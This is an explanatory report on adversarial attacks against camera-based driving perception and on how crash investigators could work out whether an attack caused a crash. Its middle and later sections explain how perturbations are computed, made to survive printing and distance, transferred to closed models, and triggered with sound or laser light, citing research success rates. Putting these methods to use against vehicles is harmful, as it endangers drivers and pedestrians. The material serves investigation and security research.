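# Adversarial attacks on camera-based driving perception and how crashes are investigated for them

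## Camera-based driving perception and what an adversarial perturbation is

Many new cars have cameras behind the windscreen and software, called perception software, that turns their images into a list of objects, signs, lanes and distances. This software usually relies on a neural network, a program that learns from large numbers of example images instead of following a programmer's description of, say, a stop sign. In 2013, two research groups independently found that they could compute small changes to an input that make such a network give a wrong output (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2025). Such changes are called adversarial perturbations. Later researchers moved from altering image files to altering physical objects, for instance by putting stickers on road signs. If a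 car crashed near an altered object, investigators would have to work out whether the alteration contributed to the crash, which is hard partly because perception software also fails without an attack.

### From the camera to the brakes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the work of a car's vision system into sensing, data processing, perception, and output to planning and control. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a study of tracing the causes of accidents in automated driving, adds a prediction stage between perception and planning.

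The camera records the scene as a grid of numbers, in which a distant stop sign is a small reddish patch. Data processing filters the image, aligns it in time with the other sensors, and may merge it with readings from radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) if the car has them. The perception network then outputs a box around the patch, the label "stop sign" and a score. It repeats this for each new image, a fraction of a second later, and a tracking step links the boxes across images and treats them as one sign that is getting closer.

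Tracking also keeps an object on record when the network misses it for a frame or two, which happens often. The record typically lasts less than three seconds without a new detection, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that commercial sign recognition systems commonly use a design it calls spatial memorization, which stores a detected sign's type and position until the vehicle has passed the sign, however long that takes.

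Prediction estimates what moving things in the scene, such as a van coming out of the side street, will do next. Planning uses the stop sign, the van's predicted movement and the route to choose a path and a speed that bring the car to a stop at the line. Control turns the plan into steering and brake commands.

An error early in this chain can affect every later stage. If the network never outputs "stop sign", the planner has no basis for planning a stop, and the controller will carry out the wrong plan correctly. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri write in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception results feed planning and control with little or no human oversight, and that later stages can amplify a mistake. They also describe end-to-end designs, in which a network maps images more or less directly to driving actions. These designs are harder to investigate because there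 may be no intermediate list of objects to show whether the software missed the sign.

Perception involves several tasks, and an attack on one does not necessarily affect the others. Object detection finds things in the image and labels them. Some detectors, such as the YOLO family, do this in one pass, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, work in two stages, which makes them slower but more accurate. Sign recognition uses the same kind of detector to identify traffic signs, such as a stop sign or a 25 mph limit. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use camera-based sign recognition.

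Lane detection finds the lane markings and the car's position between them, and lane-centering systems steer by the result. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a pattern resembling dirt on the road surface shifted the detected lane to the left, and the car steered left. Distance estimation relies on cues such as an object's apparent size, its position on the road and how both change from frame to frame, because a single camera image contains no measurement of distance. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, but cars that rely on cameras alone, such as Teslas with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, lack that independent check.

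Each detection comes with a score, typically between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly the network's output favours a label. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards any detection that scores below it. In an example from *Rogue Signs* (2018), an early study of attacks on sign recognition, the software correctly rejects a harmless sign as a false detection because its score is low. The attack in that study altered such signs until the software accepted them as traffic signs.

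Feng and colleagues describe a threshold that worked badly with no attacker involved. LAV, an open-source driving system that won a 2021 competition, computes a braking score from its telephoto camera and brakes hard whenever the score exceeds 0.1. On an ordinary stretch of road without a red light, the score stays near zero. In a roundabout, a red truck ahead shared some visual features with a red traffic light, and the score hovered around 0.2. The car stopped dead in the roundabout, where a following car could have run into it. With the threshold at 0.5, the car drove through normally in simulation, though a higher threshold would presumably also make the system slower to react to some real red lights. An adversarial perturbation may therefore only have to push a score past a threshold, rather than make the network certain of something false. That threshold depends on the settings of the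 particular vehicle, and there can be many settings. Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, has more than 1,100 configurable parameters.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

How a perception error leads to a crash depends heavily on whether the human or the system is responsible for driving. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), distinguishes the two cases in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order uses the six levels of driving automation, 0 to 5, defined by the engineering society SAE. A Level 2 driver assistance system controls both steering and speed, but the human must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, is designed to perform the whole driving task under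 stated conditions.

The name on a car doesn't reliably show which class its driving system belongs to. NHTSA classes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) as driver assistance that relies exclusively on cameras, as quoted in CarComplaints' *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla's Cybercab belongs to the other class. A small number of Cybercabs began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, without a permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Even manufacturers have mixed up the two classes in their crash reports, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections.

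Suppose a perturbation hides a stop sign from a car's camera system. If the car's sign recognition only shows an icon on the dashboard, the icon fails to appear but the driver can still see the sign, so it would be a stretch to call the perturbation the cause of a crash. A car under Level 2 control may drive on towards the junction, and the driver is supposed to notice and brake. An investigator then has to ask whether the driver was watching, whether the system gave a warning, and whether there was time to act on it. The perturbation may be one of several causes. In a car with no human controls, nobody can step in, so the missed sign leads more directly to the crash. The investigator still has to check whether another part of the vehicle, such as another sensor or a stored map, should have caught the mistake. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems tend to record more data than driver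 assistance systems, so investigators will often have better evidence when a car with an automated driving system crashes.

### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to what a camera captures, chosen so that a trained model gives a wrong output. People usually find the change by optimization, a computation that repeatedly adjusts a pattern until the model errs. Vassilev and colleagues call the whole altered input an adversarial example, and they call attacks that work this way on a trained model evasion. They distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which an attacker interferes with the model during training.

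People often still recognize the scene correctly. The change may be too small to notice, or it may be visible but something drivers would ignore, such as a sticker. One explanation that Vassilev and colleagues mention is that networks rely on different visual features than humans do.

An adversarial perturbation leaves the vehicle's computer untouched. The software runs exactly as its developers released it, so an examination for tampering would find nothing wrong. Breaking into the computer is a different kind of attack, in which an intruder alters the software, the stored data or the messages between components. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to ordinary cybersecurity.

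Plain vandalism differs in another way, because the model makes no mistake about the image it receives. If someone pulls a bag over a stop sign, the camera has no stop sign to capture, and a human driver unfamiliar with the junction would miss it too. The same is largely true if someone puts up a real stop sign where none belongs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) formally defines a fake sign as an adversarial attack only if people do not perceive it as the sign in question and it looks inconspicuous in everyday surroundings. In the paper's user study, 21% of participants took its own generated objects for a normal stop sign, compared with 68% for a rival method that included the word "STOP", which is too many to count as an attack on the machine alone.

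Outside the laboratory, adversarial perturbations are harder to distinguish from other changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. It found 100 adversarial examples, which people had made by cropping, masking or blurring the images rather than by using optimization. Someone who wanted to fool cars might well use an equally crude method, such as trying pieces of tape on a sign until cars stopped detecting it, and the result would look a lot like vandalism.

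Natural failures are the hardest to distinguish from attacks because the output can be identical. If a car ahead drops out of the system's object list, the list looks the same whether the cause was sun glare or a printed pattern. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's FSD for crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine such incidents and an investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It also quotes NHTSA's finding that in a group of these crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The case was still open on July 2, 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more material in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

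Some objects also mislead a network by accident. Feng and colleagues cite a Tesla on Autopilot that braked sharply for a stop sign pictured in a billboard advertisement. People can also use natural effects deliberately to mislead a network. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier output 80 km/h.

### Hiding, appearing, and what the attacker knows

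Wang and colleagues sort attacks on sign recognition by their effect. A hiding attack makes the system miss a sign that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not. The same terms apply to cars and pedestrians. A hiding attack on a stop sign could send the car through a junction without stopping. An appearing attack would more likely make the car stop suddenly on an open road, where it could be hit from behind. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) adds attacks that make the system misread a sign, either as a particular other sign or as any wrong one. An attack that makes the software read a stop sign as a speed limit is both a hiding and an appearing attack, because the system misses the stop sign and reports a speed limit sign that is not there.

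Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. Vassilev and colleagues say researchers study this case mainly to test systems against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to feed it inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its learned values.

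Commercial driving software is closed to outsiders, and Wang and colleagues know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer it, so an attack on a production car will nearly always be black-box. Attackers usually build the perturbation on a surrogate model that they can inspect and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. It is far from certain, so a high success rate in a white-box experiment is weak evidence of what the same pattern would do to a car on the road.

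### Presence, cause and intent

An investigator who suspects an attack has to determine whether a perturbation was present, whether it caused the failure, and whether someone intended it. A yes to one of these questions does not establish a yes to the others.

To establish presence, an investigator examines the scene and images of it for anything in the camera's view that could make a model err in the way an adversarial perturbation does. Finding such a thing doesn't show that it affected the car that crashed. Most of the published attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial vehicles had no effect, so an investigator could find an adversarial pattern on a stop sign even though glare or a distracted driver caused the crash.

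Whether a pattern caused a crash is a question about one vehicle, running one version of its software, on one approach to the junction. The pattern must have caused a perception error, and that error must have led to the crash. Under driver assistance, the human driver's response also affects whether the car crashes. An object can change what a driving system does without being an adversarial perturbation. The red truck in the roundabout caused the LAV system to brake, in the sense that the car drove on when Feng and colleagues removed the truck from the simulation, but nobody had designed the truck to have that effect.

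If an adversarial perturbation is by definition a change that someone chose in order to fool a model, then finding one implies that somebody, at some time, set out to fool a model. It doesn't follow that the person who put it beside this road wanted to fool this car, let alone cause a crash. A research team might have left a test poster behind, or someone might have copied a striking pattern from the internet as decoration. Strips of tape that look accidental can also have been placed deliberately. The pattern alone will rarely establish intent, so the investigator needs evidence of who put it up, when, and what they knew about the vehicles that would pass.

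## How a perturbation is computed and made to work outdoors

Most published attacks compute the perturbation rather than find it by trial and error, for example by sticking pieces of tape on a sign until cars stop detecting it. A trained network is a long formula, so anyone with a copy can calculate how each pixel affects the output. The calculation is easiest to follow for a model much simpler than the ones in cars.

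### Why small changes add up

Suppose a model scores an image for "stop sign" by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, called a weight, and adding up the results. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The image has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pixels, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1. If the model reports a sign whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it no longer reports a sign that scored 1.2 before the attack. Each pixel has moved by two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which hardly anyone would notice.

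Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this in general form. Write $w$ for the list of weights, $x$ for the image and $\eta$ for the perturbation. The score of the altered image is then

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

and the last term is the shift. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker gets the largest shift by changing every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With $n$ pixels and an average weight size of $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$. More pixels therefore make the shift larger without making any single change more visible.

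Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel. If every weight in the example has a size of 0.01, randomly brightening or darkening each pixel by 0.01 typically moves the score by about 0.01, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieves.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the computed perturbation on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. It raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

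The networks in cars are not linear, and researchers disagree about how much of their behaviour the linear explanation accounts for. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are close enough to linear, since designers choose nearly linear building blocks to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. If it held, an image and its perturbed version would lie in the same region, within which the network acts as a single linear formula. The study found them in different regions, and found the network's response less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The example with 10,000 pixels is therefore probably best taken as an intuition, though the method that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from it does work on non-linear networks.

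### Following the gradient

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel. For any particular image, though, a computer can calculate the gradient, which gives for each pixel how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient in place of the weights:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

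Here $x$ is the original image, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the network's learned weights. The loss $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, "sign" keeps only the plus or minus for each pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. After training has adjusted $\theta$ to lower the loss, the attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss.

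To get a particular wrong label, such as a speed limit, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the second term instead of adding it. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker can use a loss that rises as the detection scores fall. The scores only have to fall below the detection threshold.

The fast method takes one large step in a direction that is only right at the starting point. Taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one usually does better. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

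$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the size of a step. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker allows, for instance all those in which no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step has gone too far.

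Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure reached similar losses from different starting points, even though the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. They started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, and repeated this for several images from two standard collections of small pictures. They conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find much better perturbations than these. Someone who has a copy of the model can therefore fool it on a single image file with a routine computation.

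The effect of each attack method still varies from model to model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) perturbed the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded video for OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. When that vehicle was within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimated distance by an average of 0.3 metres, the fast gradient sign method by 18 metres, and a refined form of projected gradient descent by 34 metres. The order was reversed on a stop sign detector from the YOLO family, whose accuracy score stayed at 95% under the refined method but dropped to 73% under the fast one and 70% under random noise. The noise had no fixed limit per pixel, so the comparison with it may not be quite equal, but the refined method, supposedly the strongest, was plainly weak on this detector.

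### Why a perturbation for one image fails on a road

All of this assumes the attacker sets the pixel values directly. On a road, the attacker can only alter an object. The printer, the light, the lens, the sensor and the camera's processing then change the pattern before the network receives it.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured part of this loss. They printed perturbed images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. They then counted how many of the images that had fooled the network as files no longer did so, and called this share the destruction rate. It was 12.5% for the fast method at the largest perturbation size they printed, and 72% for an iterated method aimed at one particular wrong label. Iterated methods find finer adjustments, which are more easily lost in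 printing and photographing.

In further tests on image files, changes in brightness and contrast did little harm to the perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of those made by iterated methods. A camera in a moving car on a dull day will produce a fair amount of blur and noise.

These were mild conditions, with normal indoor lighting and the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with a newer phone, but printing destroyed the perturbations from both the fast method and projected gradient descent, and the network classified the photographs correctly. The difference may be due to equipment, which would show how fragile the effect is.

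Distance also makes the attack harder. A sign that fills 100 × 100 pixels fills only 50 × 50 when the car is twice as far away. In the linear example, this leaves 2,500 pixels that can change the score instead of 10,000. Each new pixel also averages four old ones, so if two had become brighter and two darker, the changes cancel.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested small printed stop signs and found that an iterated perturbation had practically no effect from a metre and a half away. From half a metre, a detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of the perturbed ones. From a metre and a half, it found 28% and 27%. The destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one.

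A pattern doesn't always weaken with distance. Lu and colleagues also printed signs with a coarser perturbation, computed for a different model. The detection rate for these signs was 70% of that for clean signs from half a metre, but only 23% from a metre and a half. A perturbation seems to work best at a particular distance and to weaken when the camera is closer or further away.

They then made larger prints, though smaller than a real stop sign, attached them one at a time to an actual sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. In one run the detector reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, and they suspected that even those two frames were ordinary errors. They argued that if a perturbation only works within a narrow band of distances, a simple majority vote over successive frames should protect the car. They left open whether anyone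 could make a pattern that works from most distances and angles.

### Averaging over many views

In the same month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it is possible. Instead of raising the loss for one image, the attacker raises the average loss over many versions of the image, each distorted at random in the way the world might distort it. In the notation used above, the task is to find

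$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[L\big(\theta, \, t(x+\delta), \, y\big)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $t$ is one random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of scale or a change of lighting. $T$ is the range of transformations the attacker has chosen, with the probability of each, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. Researchers call the method expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues aim at a chosen wrong label and use a penalty on visible differences in place of the fixed limit $S$, but the principle is the same.

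At every step, the computer draws a new handful of random transformations, calculates the gradient through each of them and follows the average. An adjustment that raises the loss from the left but lowers it from the right cancels out, leaving adjustments that raise the loss from most viewpoints. The average can also include colour errors. Athalye and colleagues found that their 3D printer reproduced colours badly and differently each time, so they treated the colour error as another random transformation.

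The best-known object in "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" is a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern computed to make a network classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network classified it as a rifle in 82, as something else wrong in 16 and as a turtle in 2. A baseball meant to be classified as an espresso was less effective, with 59 photographs classified as an espresso, 31 as something else wrong and 10 as a baseball.

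Making an attack work across a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, and the attack may fail from views outside the range the attacker chose. In tests of *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on a two-stage detector, two of three printed stop signs misled the detector from five feet away and 45 degrees to the side. At 60 degrees, from the same distance, the detector recognized all three.

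An attacker on a road also has to work within the surface of one object. Algorithms written for image files spread their changes over the whole picture, including the sky and the trees, which nobody can repaint and which look different from every position anyway. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined this restriction with printable colours and changing views in a single formula:

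$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert + \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[L\big(\theta, \, x_i + a_i(M \cdot \delta), \, y^*\big)\Big]$$

$M$ is a mask, a grid with ones where the attacker may change the object and zeros everywhere else. The first term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The last term is an average like the one before, taken over images $x_i$ of the object under different conditions, with $a_i$ turning and scaling the pattern along with the object. The attacker minimizes this term because $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. Eykholt and colleagues included both real photographs and artificially distorted ones among the $x_i$, because artificial distortions may miss some physical effects.

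The non-printability score (NPS) comes from earlier work on fooling face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the differences between that colour and every colour the printer can produce, so the product is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly. The score is the sum of these products, and it is low for a pattern that will print roughly as computed.

In the linear example, if the mask limits the attacker to a tenth of the image, each of the 1,000 available pixels must change by 0.1 to shift the score by 1, instead of 0.01 when all 10,000 can change. This is one reason perturbations on real objects tend to be bold patches that anybody can see. Another, which Eykholt and colleagues point out, is that a camera has to be able to pick up the change. Since they couldn't make the pattern invisible, they shaped the mask so that the result looked like graffiti.

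### Attacking a model one cannot inspect

The formulas above all contain $\theta$, which a carmaker does not publish, so attackers usually rely on transfer from a surrogate model.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation of why perturbations transfer between models. To fool a model, a perturbation only has to push the input far enough in roughly the right direction, rather than to one exact point. Models that learn the same task from similar images end up with similar weights, so a push that lowers the score in one model tends to lower it in another.

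Extending the linear example shows why the effect is usually partial. Suppose a second model also has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, and their signs match the first model's at three quarters of the pixels. The perturbation computed on the first model pushes the second model's score the right way at 7,500 pixels and the wrong way at 2,500. The score shifts by 0.5 instead of 1, which may not be enough to cross the threshold. If the signs match at only half the pixels, the score doesn't shift at all.

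Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbed digits on one network and tested them on two other models. Of the digits that the first network got wrong, a simple, nearly linear model gave the same wrong answer for 54.6%, and a deliberately non-linear model did so for 16%. They concluded that similar, roughly linear behaviour accounts for much but not all of transfer. The doubts about the linear explanation also apply here.

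Car software differs from a surrogate in how it processes images as well as in its weights. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested two standard detectors on stop signs that had fooled a classifier in an early version of Eykholt and colleagues' work. Neither detector was fooled. The classifier, which stood in for a detector, had received a picture already cropped to the sign and resized. A detector has to find the sign itself and places its box somewhat differently each time, so the pattern must also withstand those shifts. Six months later, ShapeShifter did fool a detector, but its makers had computed their pattern on that same detector.

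A commercial system adds unknown camera processing, thresholds and tracking. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations on production cars, and 28 had no effect.

The other route is to query the target repeatedly. Chen and colleagues describe SimBA, a method that needs no gradient. It picks a small change at random, for instance to one pixel, and tries both adding and subtracting it. It keeps whichever version lowers the model's score for the correct label, then repeats with another change. After enough queries, the small reductions add up much as they do in the linear example.

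This works well against a model that accepts image files and returns scores. With a car, the attacker may see only a dashboard icon, which doesn't show when a change has lowered the score a little without hiding the sign. Each query would also require altering a real object and driving past it again. An attacker who owns the same kind of car could still use it to test a few finished patterns and keep the best, which takes fewer drives and would remove much of the uncertainty about transfer. For an investigator, signs of such testing might be better evidence of intent than the pattern itself.

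### Which car, which distance, which version

A perturbation is computed by solving an optimization problem for a particular model and a particular range of views. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) reports that image files perturbed on two different networks carry distinct statistical traces, which a classifier can usually tell apart. A pattern on a roadside sign might well affect one car but not the next one, from a different manufacturer. If other cars passed the same sign safely that day, that is only weak evidence that the pattern was harmless to the car that crashed. Investigators are probably more tempted to make the opposite mistake. They could photograph the sign, run the picture through a free detector, see the detector fail and think the case solved, when the test shows only that the pattern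 can fool that detector.

A perturbation may affect two versions of one manufacturer's software differently. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a new version of their digit-recognition network to resist attacks by including perturbed images in its training. Perturbations computed on the old version with the fast method caused errors in 89.4% of cases on that version and 19.6% on the new one. A routine update to a car might make much less difference, or might make the car more vulnerable. An investigator can only find out by running the version that was in the car at the time of the crash, and will have to ask the manufacturer for it if an update has since gone out.

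The views matter as much as the version. The investigator needs images that match the car's actual approach, because a test from ten metres, straight on and in sunshine, is little evidence of what happened to a car that came round a bend at dusk. Lu and colleagues found it useful to take several images from each position, because a detector's ordinary errors occurred at random while the effects of a perturbation were fairly consistent.

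The result can also depend on whether the test uses the object or a file. If the police find the original artwork on a suspect's computer, feeding the file straight into the driving software leaves out the effects of the printer and the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* also describes perturbations computed from the network's output on images that had been printed and photographed. Many of these reduced the network's accuracy on the photographs to zero but performed poorly as files. A harmless result from the file therefore doesn't show that the printed pattern is harmless, and the investigator should test the object from the scene, or a faithful copy of it, through the same type of camera.

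## Printed patterns, light and written words as means of attack

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by where the change happens: in the scene, in light directed into the camera, or on the camera itself. Investigators can test an object from the scene only if the attack used one. A sticker on a stop sign stays there until someone removes it, but a laser beam disappears when it is switched off, and a scratched lens leaves the scene with the car. A pattern in the scene can affect every passing car, whereas a change to the camera affects only the car that carries it, on every road it takes. Other cars passing safely is therefore no evidence against tampering with the crashed car's camera.

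### Stickers and posters on signs

Much of the early work attacked road signs, and three of its designs are still reference points. Eykholt and colleagues developed one of them, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). They put computed stickers on a real stop sign, and the network they targeted classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. That network was only a classifier, though, and an early version of the pattern did not fool standard detectors.

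In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2019), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues attacked detectors directly, using both hiding and appearing attacks. Because a single pattern rarely works at every distance, the appearing attack combines a long-range pattern with a short-range one. The best success rate was 92.4%, over distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. A car at 50 km/h covers those 25 metres in less than two seconds, so the test shows little about how the attack would perform earlier in an approach, when a car would normally start to brake.

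*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE) followed in 2022. Its patterns also had to work despite random blur and loss of resolution, which simulated the view from a camera in a moving car. The paper tested hiding, appearing and misreading attacks in sunshine, under cloud and at night, conditions much closer to a real drive than RP2's laboratory images. However, the attackers still computed the patterns on a detector they could inspect.

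These attacks leave the pattern itself as evidence. If someone removes it before the police arrive, there may still be traces of adhesive, or a clean patch on an otherwise dirty sign. The pattern for a hiding attack is usually on or near the sign that the car missed. A poster that makes a detector report a nonexistent sign can hang on any wall or fence in the camera's view, so a search of only the traffic signs could easily miss it.

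### Patterns on the road surface

Lane detection outputs a position rather than a label, so the further an attack shifts the detected lane, the further the car steers off course. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, published in 2021, Sato, Shen and colleagues designed patterns that look like dirt on the road and tested them on OpenPilot's lane centering in 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives. More than 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, on average in less than a second, which is faster than a driver typically reacts.

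Such a pattern has to work even after the car has started to veer off course, because each steering error moves the camera and slightly changes its view of the road. Sato and colleagues therefore had to calculate how the car would drift and compute a pattern that would keep misleading the system along that path.

A second paper from 2021, *Too Good to Be Safe*, exploits a lane detector's sensitivity. Developers want the software to find worn and faded lane markings, but software that sensitive can also pick up faint marks that somebody has added. A driver may not notice these marks or may ignore them.

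Patterns on the road can also affect other tasks. He and colleagues describe an attack on distance estimation that disguises its pattern as a road marking. It works because models that estimate distance from a single camera rely heavily on the road around an object. They also describe how posters laid on the road mislead detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. A car could therefore misjudge the distance to an unaltered vehicle because of a pattern on the road in front of it.

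The trace is a mark on the road that looks like dirt, a repair or paint, and traffic and rain wear it away. Photographs taken from the height and position of the car's camera are more useful than photographs from directly above, which may give a poor idea of what the camera captured. A camera behind a windscreen views the road at a shallow angle, which makes a long pattern look short.

### Patterns on other vehicles

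A pattern on the vehicle ahead can make the following car fail to detect that vehicle or misjudge how far away it is. He and colleagues cite printed patches that caused average distance errors of more than 6 metres in real driving video, and textures covering a whole vehicle that caused errors of more than 10 metres. The following car may brake too late if the vehicle ahead seems further away than it is, or brake unnecessarily if it seems closer.

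Most tests of patterns that cover a whole vehicle have used computer graphics or scale models, partly because wrapping a real car is expensive. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a full-size sedan. They used 394 outdoor photographs of the car with and without the camouflage, taken from different sides and distances and from a rooftop. They then counted how often each of several freely available detectors missed the car.

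The camouflage worked far less well outdoors than on the screen:

| Detector | Digital test, plain car | Digital test, camouflaged | Real car, plain | Real car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% missed | 59.50% missed | 3.87% missed | 17.00% missed |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% missed | 63.20% missed | 4.66% missed | 10.50% missed |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% missed | 63.27% missed | 0.00% missed | 2.50% missed |

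For YOLOv5, the camouflage increased the miss rate by about 31 percentage points in the digital test and about 13 on the real car. For RT-DETR, a newer type of detector that probably relies more on the whole image than on local texture, the increase was 50 points in the digital test but only 2.5 on the real car.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The detectors missed even the plain car far more often in the digital images, so those images were harder. Relative to the plain car, YOLOv5's miss rate roughly doubled in the digital test and more than quadrupled outdoors. Di and colleagues had computed the pattern for a different car model and an older detector, YOLOv3, and stretched and enlarged it to fit the sedan. A pattern designed for the sedan from the start might have a stronger effect. About a week passed between the photographs of the plain car and those of the camouflaged one, and differences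 in light or camera position may help explain why two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the camouflaged car slightly less often than the plain one.

Even so, YOLOv5 detected the camouflaged car in 83% of the photographs. Di and colleagues suggest that the uncovered windows, wheels and headlights gave the detectors enough information to recognise the car. In 200 further photographs taken between late afternoon and dusk, YOLOv5 detected the car in 92.4%, presumably because the camera no longer captured the fine detail of the pattern. Testing the camouflage at noon could therefore exaggerate its effect on a crash that happened at dusk.

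A camouflaged car is hard to overlook, but it may not be at the scene. If the car behind it swerved and hit something else, the camouflaged car could have driven on, and video from the crashed car or others nearby may be the only record of the pattern. After a rear-end collision, investigators are more likely to have the pattern itself, although the impact may have torn the part that faced the camera.

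### Sound and laser light as a trigger

*TPatch* (2024) presents a roadside patch that takes effect only when someone directs sound at a car's camera. An attacker can therefore target one car, whereas a pattern that fooled every passing car would soon attract attention. The sound disturbs the sensors that the camera uses to steady its image, which distorts the image. The attackers compute the patch so that it misleads the software only when distorted in this way. It can make the software miss an object, detect one that isn't there or mislabel one. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes Poltergeist, an attack that uses sound without a patch.

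*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sound with a laser. Many digital cameras read their sensor row by row rather than all at once, which engineers call a rolling shutter. A light that flickers in step with this process is on only while certain rows are recording, so it appears in the image as a coloured stripe. In L-HAWK, the stripe falls across a patch at the roadside, and together they mislead the detector.

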